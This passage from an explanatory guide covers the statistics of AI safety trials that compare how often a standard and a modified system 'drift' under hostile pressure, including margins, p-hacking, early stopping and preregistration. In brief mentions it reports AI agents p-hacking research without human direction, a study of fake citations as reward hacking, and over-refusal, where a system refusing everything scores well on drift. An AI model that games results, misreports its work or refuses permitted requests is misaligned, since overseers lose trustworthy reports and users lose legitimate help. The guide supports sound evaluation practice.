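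For paired yes-or-no data, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval with the mid-p version of McNemar's test. This interval adds one imaginary scenario to each kind of disagreement before applying the usual formula. In the worst artificial case, it contained the true gap 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because its software draws random guesses from the prior, and fewer of those guesses fit the data as more data accumulate.

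In the 20-scenario example with no disagreements, the Bonett–Price interval runs from about −13 to 13 points, which reflects the uncertainty much better than an interval of zero width. For the invented trial, the disagreement counts become 23 and 7 out of 202, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 13.1 points instead of 2.9 to 13.1. The choice of interval makes almost no difference with 200 scenarios, but a team with 30 should follow the newer advice.

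### When a more complex model is worth it

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one system drifts less than another, which people often wrongly expect from a p-value. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a simple version for outcomes in several categories. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which, when uniform, treats every possible mix of categories as equally plausible. Applied to the four cells of the invented trial, this method gives a probability of about 99.9% that the modified system has the lower drift rate. Someone who doubted beforehand that such modifications work would use a more sceptical prior and get a lower probability.

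*Don't Pass@k* also recommends declaring a difference only when two systems' intervals do not overlap. This is a poor rule for paired data. In the invented trial, the Wilson intervals are roughly 15% to 26% for the standard system and 8% to 17% for the modified one. They overlap, although the paired test gives strong evidence of a difference. The team should instead look at the interval for the difference between the two systems' rates.

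Mixed-effects models are useful when a trial has several layers, such as rewordings within scenarios and runs within rewordings. For yes-or-no outcomes, a basic version is:

log-odds of drift = β₀ + β₁M + uᵢ + vᵢM

M is 1 for the modified system and 0 for the standard one, and β₁ is the typical effect of the modification. The term uᵢ lets scenario i be harder or easier than average for both systems, while vᵢ lets the modification help more in some scenarios than in others.

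Published analyses often include only the uᵢ term. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, uses it to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. Leaving out vᵢ can be a serious mistake in a comparison with many runs per scenario, because each new run then counts as fresh evidence about how the systems compare on other scenarios. In the earlier design with 54 scenarios and ten runs each, a comparable model for the difference in drift rates would give a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of the correct 2.8. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes models with varying effects among its checks. For ratings from 1 to 5, it uses an ordinal version, which doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

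These models also help when a team wants results for small groups of scenarios. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend Bayesian multilevel models for nested data, particularly with fewer than 20 observations per group. Partial pooling in these models pulls uncertain group estimates towards the overall average. Suppose the invented trial has ten types of pressure with 20 scenarios each, and the gap for one type is 25 points. If true gaps typically vary by 5 points between types, partial pooling reduces that estimate to about 13 points. The team is then less likely to over-interpret a gap that is large by chance.

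These models require more assumptions than simpler tests. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that users must choose priors and run a series of checks on whether the calculation has worked, while a t-test takes one line of code. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied mixed-effects models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, said in its announcement, *New Report*, that well-specified statistical models gave similar scores to simple averages, with narrower intervals. This may not hold for badly specified models.

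A sensible compromise is to make the simple paired analysis the main one and use the complex model as a check, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does with reviews grouped by scientific paper. If their results differ, the team should find out which assumption causes the difference.

The team should also convert a mixed model's result back into drift rates before reporting it. In the invented trial, comparing the systems within scenarios gives an odds ratio of 22/6, or about 3.7, while comparing their overall drift rates gives an odds ratio of only 1.8. Both are correct, but they measure different things. A reader could easily take 3.7 to mean that the standard system drifts nearly four times as often, when it actually drifts 1.7 times as often.

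## What result should count as success?

The invented trial gave a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.1 points for the reduction in drift. If the team only wanted to show that the modification reduces drift, it has succeeded, because the interval excludes zero. If the modification is worth deploying only when it reduces drift by at least 5 points, the trial hasn't shown that it is worth deploying, because a true reduction of 3 or 4 points would also fit the data.

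People often confuse the significance level with the margin. The significance level is the false-positive rate the team accepts when there is no true difference. The margin, which the team fixes in advance, is the smallest difference that matters. A result that meets a stricter significance level gives more confidence that a difference exists, but that difference may still be too small to matter.

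*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how the software around a model affects its safety scores. One arrangement, called ReAct, had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.017), but the effect was reliably smaller than 2 points, the study's threshold for a difference relevant to deployment. Such results are common in studies as large as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials.

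### Drifting less, no more, or about the same

Medical regulators distinguish three claims that a comparison can support. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines each claim by where the 95% confidence interval lies. The table applies these definitions to the invented trial, where the gap is the standard system's drift rate minus the modified system's. The 3-point and 5-point margins are examples.

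| Claim | Where the interval must lie | Does 2.9 to 13.1 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the modified system drifts less | Above 0 | Yes |
| Superiority by a margin: it drifts at least 5 points less | Above 5 | No |
| Non-inferiority: it drifts at most 3 points more | Above −3 | Yes |
| Equivalence: the rates differ by at most 3 points | Between −3 and 3 | No |

With 200 scenarios, the team would have needed an observed gap of just over 10 points to show an improvement of at least 5 points. If the true gap is 8 points, the trial has to distinguish 8 from 5, a difference of 3 points. That takes about 1,160 scenarios for 80% power, by the earlier sample-size formula.

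Non-inferiority is the natural claim when a modification is meant to do something other than reduce drift, such as make the system cheaper to run. The developer then only needs to show that any increase in drift is smaller than the margin.

Showing equivalence means ruling out a large difference in either direction. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One test must reject the hypothesis that the modified system drifts more by at least the margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it drifts less by at least the margin. Running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margins. The European Medicines Agency asks for a 95% interval, which is the same as running each test at the stricter 2.5% level.

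Whether the test uses a 90% or a 95% interval can decide the result. Suppose two systems each drift in 40 of 200 scenarios, including 14 in which only the first drifts and 14 in which only the second does. The difference in their drift rates is zero, with a 90% interval from −4.4 to 4.4 points and a 95% interval from −5.2 to 5.2. With a 5-point margin, the systems pass the test if it uses the 90% interval but fail if it uses the 95% interval.

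A trial of equivalence also has to be large. Both tests must pass, so for 80% power overall each needs 90%, which replaces the 0.84 in the earlier formula with 1.28. If the true gap is zero and the systems disagree in 14% of scenarios, a 5-point margin and a 90% interval require:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.14 / 0.05² ≈ 480

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose a developer tests a cheaper version of its system on 50 scenarios. The old version drifts in 10 and the new one in 12. In 3 scenarios only the old version drifts, and in 5 only the new one does. McNemar's test gives p = 0.73, so the developer reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in drift rate runs from a 7 percentage point decrease to a 15 point increase, so the trial was too small to rule out that the new version is much worse.

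Counting a non-significant difference as success rewards weak trials. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises replication projects that counted a second non-significant result as a success, because a small enough sample will almost always produce one. A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" likewise has an incentive to run fewer scenarios. A non-inferiority test removes that incentive, because a smaller trial has a wider confidence interval and is less likely to pass.

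AI developers rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. It also examined 1,707 published comparisons and found 145 in which the compressed model and the original had identical accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. A claim that two systems drift equally should therefore include the number of scenarios in which their outcomes differ.

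Poor scenarios or a poor judge make the problem worse. If the scenarios are too mild to make either system drift, both rates will be near zero and the systems will look equivalent. A judge that misses half the drift in both arms will halve the measured gap. These faults mostly make success harder to show in a superiority trial, but the European Medicines Agency warns that they increase the risk of a false success in non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Claims of non-inferiority or equivalence therefore need the positive control.

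### Where the margin comes from

The margin should depend on how much harm a difference would do. For a service that receives 10,000 hostile conversations a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 additional cases of drift daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the system does when it drifts.

Published margins vary widely, and so do the reasons for them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similarly high deviation scores were equivalent, partly because they differed from a more faithful group by 30 to 48 points. This justification is weak because a large difference between the groups doesn't make a 5-point difference within one of them harmless. The European Medicines Agency rejects the similar argument that if a drug works much better than a placebo, it is acceptable for patients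 to lose a large part of that benefit.

*NOLLI* (2026), which compared models on English and Korean puzzles, used a margin of 10 points, the same tolerance as its difficulty bands. Four models showed significant differences under McNemar's test, but all the differences were under 5 points and so within the margin. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would allow a 12% drift rate to nearly double.

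If a team can't run enough scenarios for the margin it wants, the European Medicines Agency says the team should admit that it can't establish the claim, rather than choose a margin it can achieve.

Some studies report the smallest margin their data would support instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" rather than evidence of equivalence. They show how large an effect the data rule out, but the reader still has to decide whether a smaller effect would matter. Kaplan's equivalence bounds have the same limitation.

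### The dispute over the 5% level

The 5% significance level is a convention, and statisticians have argued for years about whether to keep it. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering it to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries and calling results between 0.5% and 5% "suggestive". One argument in the paper uses the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to between 14 and 26. The paper also argues that, as in the earlier example of 1,000 modifications, more than a third of significant results at the 5% level can be false when few of the tested effects are real.

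The invented trial would meet the stricter 0.5% standard, but with some luck, because its power to detect an 8-point gap at that level would have been about 59% instead of 86%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that keeping the same power takes about 70% more data, or 340 scenarios here. Machete (2026) objects in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that they did not quantify how many real effects researchers would miss if studies stayed the same size.

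Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that 0.5% is as arbitrary as 5%. Benjamin and colleagues had pointed out that psychology findings with p-values below 0.5% replicated about twice as often as those between 0.5% and 5%. Lakens and colleagues answered that some of the weaker findings may have come from researchers trying different analyses until one was significant, and that even the stronger ones replicated only 49% of the time. They also feared that larger original studies would leave less money for replications. They want researchers to choose a level before collecting data and explain the choice, ideally by weighing the harm a false positive would do against the harm a false negative would do. The best level may be above or below 5%.

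Their advice matters most when the trial is looking for an increase in drift. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 modifications on 200 scenarios each. Of these, 100 raise the drift rate by 8 points and 900 have no effect. A one-sided test, which looks only for increases, gives roughly these results if the systems disagree as often as in the invented trial:

| Significance level | False alarms | Missed increases | Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Total cost if a miss costs 20 times as much |
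|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 32 | 37 | 645 |
| 5% | 45 | 8 | 53 | 205 |
| 10% | 90 | 4 | 94 | 170 |

Losses are in units of one false alarm. If both errors are equally bad, the strict level is the best of the three. If a false alarm means a week of extra testing while a miss means releasing a system that gives dangerous advice, the lenient level is best. Applying the 0.5% level in that case would let through almost a third of the harmful modifications. Benjamin and colleagues don't recommend using it this way, since they describe their proposal as a standard of evidence, not policy action.

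A non-inferiority test reverses the roles of the two errors. The null hypothesis is that the modified system is worse by at least the margin, so a false positive means approving a harmful system. A strict significance level therefore protects users, but it requires the developer to run more scenarios or hold back some acceptable systems. This is a good reason to use non-inferiority tests for release decisions.

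McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, go further and reject fixed cut-offs. They argue that an effect of exactly zero is implausible in most research on people, so rejecting it tells us little. This seems true of modified AI systems too, because almost any change to the weights will change some answers. McShane and colleagues would treat the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside earlier findings, the quality of the data, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019), in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, made a similar appeal with more than 800 signatories.

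The great advantage of this approach for a safety test is that nobody could use a p-value of 0.73 to dismiss a possible 15-point increase in the cheaper system's drift. But a developer has to decide whether to release the system, and if it weighs the evidence freely after seeing it, it can usually find a reason to release. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that the remedy for misreading non-significant results is to explain the mistake, not to retire the test. Bayesian Spectacles' *Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater* would drop the label "significant" but keep hypothesis tests.

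The two papers are closer on release decisions than their titles suggest. McShane and colleagues say that regulatory and business decisions should depend on costs and benefits, and Lakens and colleagues would ideally set the significance level the same way. A team can follow both by fixing a decision rule based on costs before the trial, then publishing the full interval so that readers with different costs can decide for themselves.

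### Several outcomes

A drift trial usually measures more than one outcome. If the team tests four unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the modification affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The team should therefore name one primary outcome in advance, here the difference in drift rate, and correct the tests of the other outcomes for multiple comparisons.

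Holm's method is a simple correction. The team orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It divides by one less at each step and stops at the first failure. Suppose the invented team has four secondary outcomes:

| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
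| Agreement with false claims | 0.015 | 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167 | Yes |
| Disclosure of private data | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| Abandoning the assigned role | 0.040 | Not tested | No |

The last p-value is below 0.05, but the procedure has already stopped. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive among the four outcomes at or below 5%, even if they are related.

Combining everything into one score avoids the correction but can hide a serious change, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run. In the invented trial, suppose 20 of the 200 scenarios concern medical advice, and these include all 6 in which only the modified system drifts. The standard system drifts in 2 of the 20 and the modified system in 8. The overall drift rate still falls from 20% with the standard system to 12% with the modified one, but the rate on medical advice rises from 10% to 40%.

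Real evaluations show similar contrasts between tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a setup with several cooperating agents was equivalent to the baseline, within 2 points, on a test of unnecessary refusals, but differed from it by 7.55 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Only 4 of the study's 12 comparisons of this kind established equivalence.

Correcting for many tests can also hide harm. The rise in medical drift has a p-value of 0.031, which would fail Holm's first threshold if the team tested ten subjects. Where a substantial increase in any behaviour is unacceptable, the team should instead require non-inferiority in every one. This needs no correction, because the system must pass every test, so adding tests doesn't give a harmful system more chances to pass. It does need enough scenarios of each kind, and 20 are far too few.

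### Why usefulness needs its own test

A system that refuses everything would have a perfect drift rate, so success must also require that the modified system is not much less useful than the standard one.

Tests with only harmful requests can miss a large loss of usefulness. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that gave no reasons. As the number of training examples increased from 256 to 2,048, the model's compliance with harmful requests in AdvBench fell from 3% to 1%, while its compliance with safe requests that sound harmful fell from 48% to 16%. When the model was instead trained on 1,024 examples that gave reasons for refusing but no statement of refusal, it complied with 71% of the safe requests and 3% of those in AdvBench.

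Measuring usefulness requires more than counting refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts answers to harmless requests into four categories, including "compliant but unhelpful", which it treats as desirable because the model did not refuse. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) sets a higher standard by also requiring answers to be substantively useful. Its raters score helpfulness and correctness without knowing which model wrote each answer. The higher standard suits a trial of drift better, because a modified system might learn to give vague answers instead of refusing.

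The team could give both systems the same 1,000 ordinary requests, including some that resemble hostile ones, and set a non-inferiority margin of 3 points. Suppose the standard system answers 900 usefully and the modified one 895. Only the standard system succeeds on 50 of the requests, and only the modified one succeeds on 45. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so the modified system passes because the largest loss in the interval is under 3 points. With only 200 requests and a similar rate of disagreement, it would fail even if the two systems tied, because the interval would extend more than 4 points in each direction.

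Some researchers combine safety and usefulness in one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score that rewards refusing harmful requests and penalises refusing harmless ones. This makes systems easy to rank, but it lets a gain in safety offset a loss in usefulness, or the reverse, at a rate no operator chose.

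Expecting a large reduction in drift can't justify a wider usefulness margin. The European Medicines Agency does not allow this reasoning when companies plan drug trials. Once a trial has demonstrated a benefit, that benefit can justify a modest loss elsewhere in the final decision.

Since the modified system has to pass both tests, neither needs a correction for multiple testing. But requiring both reduces the chance of success. If the trial has 86% power for drift and 80% for usefulness, and the two results are independent, a modification that truly meets both conditions will pass both tests only about 69% of the time. Planning each test for 90% power raises that to 81%.

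## What goes wrong when the threshold is chosen after the results?

The invented team could say that its modification cuts drift by 40%, from 20% to 12%. Suppose it then announces that any reduction of at least 30% counts as success. The modification passes, but the team chose the threshold after seeing the result. If the reduction had been 25%, it could have chosen a threshold of 20%.

The 30% threshold also doesn't account for the uncertainty in the result. The 95% interval around the 40% reduction runs from about 16% to 57%, so the true reduction could be well below 30%. In percentage points, the interval starts at 2.9, so a team that had committed beforehand to a 5-point gain would have to report that the trial fell short.

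### More choices, more false positives

Moving the threshold is one form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The simplest form is to measure many things and report whichever comes out significant. If a modification has no effect and the team tests twenty independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

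About half of these false positives would make the modification look harmful, but the chance of at least one apparent improvement is still 40%. Holm's method corrects for this only if the team applies it to every outcome it tested, including those it would rather leave out.

There can be just as many choices with a single outcome. Suppose the judge rates the severity of drift from 1 to 7, and the team chooses one of the six possible cut-offs for drift after seeing the results. The six results overlap, since a conversation with a score of 6 counts as drift under five of the cut-offs, so the risk of a false positive is lower than with six independent tests. But if the scores are spread evenly over the scale, the chance that at least one cut-off gives a spurious significant difference is still roughly 20%.

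The team could also choose the turn at which it scores drift, or leave out a type of attack on which the modified system did badly. A reason for leaving it out is usually easy to find, such as that the attack was unrealistic. With six cut-offs, four rules for choosing the turn, and the option to leave out one of ten attack types or none, there are 6 × 4 × 11 = 264 versions of the same comparison.

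The p-value is still too small if the team, instead of trying all 264, looks at the data, picks one analysis that seems reasonable, and would have picked another had the data looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It can mislead honest researchers because they run only one test and don't feel that they are searching.

### Repeated looks and valid early stopping

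Another choice is when to stop. Suppose the team tests its results after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 scenarios, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant gap, and stopping at that moment prevents later data from shrinking it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this produces a false positive when two treatments are equally good:

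| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Researchers who can test their data an unlimited number of times as it comes in are certain to get a significant result eventually. Analysing results early was common in medicine when Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials. Of those trials, 33 had analysed their results while still running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

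Looking at the results early can save a team money if the effect is large. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting medical trials, also mentions checking for harm and for trials that are unlikely to meet their objectives. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that adding data after a non-significant result also raises the chance of detecting a real effect. A team can keep these benefits without the extra false positives if it plans the looks in advance.

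Pocock's method uses a stricter significance level at every look at the data. For five looks, the level is 0.0158, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In one lymphoma trial, tumours responded in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The final p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single test. It was not significant under the five-look rule, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

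The invented trial's p-value of 0.004 would pass at the fifth look. But the stricter level reduces power, so to keep it at 80% the team would have to plan for about 210 scenarios instead of 170, although it would often stop before using them all.

A newer approach allows the team to look after every scenario. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read stock charts, describes a version based on betting. Applied to the invented trial, it works like this:

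1. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each scenario, it bets half its current stake that, if only one system drifts, it will be the standard one.
3. If only the standard system drifts, the stake grows by half. If only the modified system drifts, the stake halves. Otherwise it stays the same.

If the modification has no effect, these are fair bets, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With a second stake on the opposite outcome, the chance that either reaches 40 is at most 5%. After 22 wins and 6 losses, the first stake ends at 1.5²² × 0.5⁶ ≈ 117, so the team could have stopped as soon as the stake reached 40. Rewordings of one scenario are not independent, so they must share a single bet. *CELEUS* (2026) uses related methods to produce confidence intervals that stay valid under constant monitoring.

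The team could also stop when its interval is narrow enough, whichever system is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian version of this rule for language models. The method requires scenarios in random order and a model that does not change during the trial. If all the mild scenarios came first, the team might stop before reaching the ones that cause drift.

### Why AI trials are especially exposed

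Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool* that prompts "can be varied without limit", which makes studies of language models especially vulnerable to forking paths. A team that wants a different result needs only to write another prompt, while a medical researcher may need another hundred patients and another year.

Suppose the invented team tries 20 new system prompts on the same 200 scenarios, and none of them has a real effect on drift. The best of the 20 will typically appear to reduce drift by about 5 points. Testing the new prompts takes 4,000 conversations, which may cost little, and if the paper reports only the best prompt, readers can't tell that the team tried 19 others.

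The winning prompt may then appear to pass a repeat test. If the team reruns it on the same scenarios at a low temperature, most answers will be similar, and so will the gap. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that such a result can look reproducible even though the researcher chose the set-up because it gave that result. The team would need to test new scenarios to find that the prompt does nothing.

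Ordinary preregistration gives less protection here than in medicine. A researcher can run an available model on every question before filing the plan, whereas a clinical researcher cannot see the outcomes of patients who have not yet joined the trial. Thomas and colleagues add that AI agents now carry out whole research projects, and that earlier studies found such agents p-hacking without human direction.

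### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose restoring the missing protection by making researchers wait for a new model. Researchers develop the method on current models, then preregister it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can tune a prompt to that model before preregistration.

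This was tested on two tasks in which the right answer was known and any effect had to be false. In the first, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share written by AI was assumed to be zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days to change what people ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

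An unscrupulous researcher could try to raise these figures by changing the set-up. Thomas and colleagues tested 11 set-ups on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some set-ups used leading instructions, and others changed the sampling settings or put ten items in one prompt. They counted a set-up as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether each set-up that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the next model released.

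| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They preregistered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared on 31 March. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20.

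A researcher trying to get around the protocol could choose the set-up most likely to carry over to the next model, such as the one that had worked on the most earlier models. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulations under the two strategies tested. It blocked at least 50% when the researcher considered only one provider's models, though some of these groups were very small. Thomas and colleagues also added genuine effects to the diary data, and these were about as easy to detect again on the next model as on the same one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

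The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs, the second day must win at least 59% of the time to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and only 2 of the 44 successful manipulations reached that figure. A model choosing between the days at random would miss the 53% threshold about 69% of the time. The observed 72.7% is therefore close to what we would expect if most of the manipulations had originally succeeded by chance. This comparison is only rough, because the models all read the same diaries.

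This weakens the claim that prompts which manipulate one model seldom work on the next. The case for a fresh test still holds, because it exposes lucky results as well as deliberate manipulation. The researcher would need to commit to a set-up before testing a newer model. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 set-ups, so a researcher who was free to search would probably have found one that worked.

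### Adapting the idea to drift

In Thomas and colleagues' tasks, the model is the measuring instrument, but a drift trial tests the model itself, so the team cannot replace its modified system with a future model. It needs new scenarios instead, and can use the 200 that the outside author keeps sealed. The team first uses the practice scenarios to settle the modification, the judge's prompt and the analysis, then freezes both systems and files its preregistration. The author releases the sealed scenarios only after that, and the team runs the planned trial once.

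Before the team files its plan, the author should also publish a hash of the sealed file. A hash is a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that changes if anyone edits the file. Publishing it keeps the scenarios secret for now and lets the team prove later that they stayed the same.

If the claim is about a method, such as fine-tuning on conversations where an assistant resists pressure, the original protocol applies almost unchanged. The team would register the training recipe, wait for the next eligible open model, and train both a modified version and a sham-modified control. The team could also use a judge model released after the preregistration, but would then need new human labels to check it.

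Sealed scenarios do not stop a team from secretly filing twenty plans and publishing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, OSF, makes every plan public after a set period.

### What the preregistration must fix

A preregistration should leave no decision that could change the result. For a trial of drift, it needs to cover at least the following:

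| Part of the trial | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Arms | Model versions, weights, system prompts, sampling and reasoning settings, and any control arms |
| Scenarios | Number, author, hash, maximum turns, and attempts per scenario |
| Drift | The exact definition, including any cut-off on a severity scale and the turn or turns that count |
| Judge | Model version and prompt, plus the size of the human-labelled sample and the correction method |
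| Refusals and failed runs | How each counts, when a rerun is allowed, and how many failures make the trial invalid |
| Analysis | One primary outcome, the statistical test, the interval, and the correction for secondary outcomes |
| Stopping | The total number of scenarios, or the number of looks and the threshold at each |
| Success | The margin for drift, the margin for usefulness, and which results would count as failure or as inconclusive |

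A good check on a plan is whether a stranger could run the trial from the document alone. AI agents audited the plan for *norregel* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Norwegian law, before the final version. They found a wrong answer in the answer key, an exclusion rule stated only as a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read. The author fixed these problems in an addendum and published the plan about 12 minutes before the first logged run.

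Without a public date, readers have only the team's word for the order of events. Liu and Gao recorded hashes of one plan before collecting the data but published them only afterwards. They acknowledge that no third party had confirmed the earlier date.

A threshold chosen before the results can still be a bad one. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) trained a small model to decline questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a share price will rise. The planned score was the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones, with a target of 42. But three-quarters of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score 75 − 25 = 50 and exceed the target. Aggarwal discovered this and dropped the measure. Before fixing its own threshold, the team in our example should check whether a system that refuses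 every request would pass.

### Changing the plan openly

Plans sometimes have to change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* had to replace 45 court opinions that were too recent for its questions. It followed a procedure in its preregistration and kept the original file so that readers could compare the two versions. An amendment should include a date, a reason, and a statement of which results the team had already seen. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) records changes to its analysis as dated amendments, each written before the recalculation it allowed.

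*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) requires a new registration if a change made after the plan is final affects the requests sent to the model, their order, or how the program reads and scores the answers. The study still waived one of its stopping rules, and disclosed the waiver.

Such records matter most when a change affects the main result. Singh's audit of compressed models counted how many published claims of equivalence rested on too few test questions. With the registered margin of 2 points, the first count was 1 of 12. The plan also mentioned using a claim's own margin where it stated one, which Singh at first took to mean the largest difference each source had reported. That raised the count to 5, and a later ruling on another issue lowered it to 4. Singh then withdrew this reading in a dated amendment, because a measured difference is a result, not a margin.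 The final count was 1 of 11.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical advice, prints each registered analysis beside the one it ran. For its first test, the registered analysis excluded empty answers and averaged the scores within each scenario. The analysis it ran scored each answer individually and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models passed the test but GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), so readers can see that the conclusion about GPT-5.2 is less secure than the others.

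A team that chooses its margin after seeing the result should say so beside the result. Aggarwal compared how often models made a prediction when shown real market figures and when shown partly invented ones. The rates differed by 0.7 points, and the 90% interval, from −2.1 to 3.1, lies within the margin of 5 points. Aggarwal states in an appendix that this margin was chosen after seeing the estimate, but calls it "pre-specified" in the main text, which would mislead anyone who skips the appendix.

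*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling every claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory. The invented team could do the same, labelling the difference in drift rate confirmatory if they had registered it as the primary outcome. If they noticed only after seeing the results that the modification worked especially well against fake orders from managers, that finding would be exploratory, however small its p-value.

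### Does preregistration stifle exploration?

A team that preregisters its plan can still run any analysis, but it can't present something it found by searching as something it predicted. This addresses the common objection that the most interesting findings are often unexpected and that a fixed plan discourages researchers from looking for them.

Exploration and confirmation can also be separate stages of the same project. Liu and Gao studied models that check computer code for security flaws using notes from another program, some of which were false. They first tried several ways of presenting the notes on one set of code. The best instruction improved accuracy by 18 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, but it failed on a second set. They then explored further ideas on a separate development set and froze the most promising one, a method that checks each note in a separate step.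 They tested it once on 300 new pairs of functions, and it improved accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.002). For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

If Liu and Gao had stopped after the first stage, they would have recommended an instruction that did not work reliably. Even real effects tend to be smaller on retesting when researchers selected them for being large. This may be why, in Kaplan's separate study of harmful medical training, Qwen drifted less on new questions than in the preliminary run.

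Preregistration has drawbacks. The team needs more scenarios, since it can't use the same ones to explore and to confirm, and it may have to publish a disappointing result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* prepared for this by registering, for each experiment, a title to use if there was no effect. It had predicted that further training would increase invented citations most where the temptation to invent them was greatest. The data did not support this prediction, and the abstract reports that.

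A full preregistration may not be worth the effort for early work. A team that is still deciding which modification to develop can test dozens of prompts informally and follow whatever looks promising. It needs a registered trial once it wants other people to rely on the result.

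## Who should repeat the trial, and what would a failure to repeat it mean?

Suppose the invented team preregistered its trial, found the 8-point gap and published it. A second laboratory can check the result in four ways, which expose different errors.

| What the second laboratory does | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Reruns the analysis code on the published transcripts | Miscalculations, undisclosed exclusions, figures that don't match the data |
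| Collects fresh answers from the same two systems on the same scenarios | Luck in the original answers, settings missing from the write-up |
| Writes new scenarios and uses its own judge | A result that depends on particular scenarios or on one judge |
| Applies the same modification to newer models | A finding that is true only of the original models |

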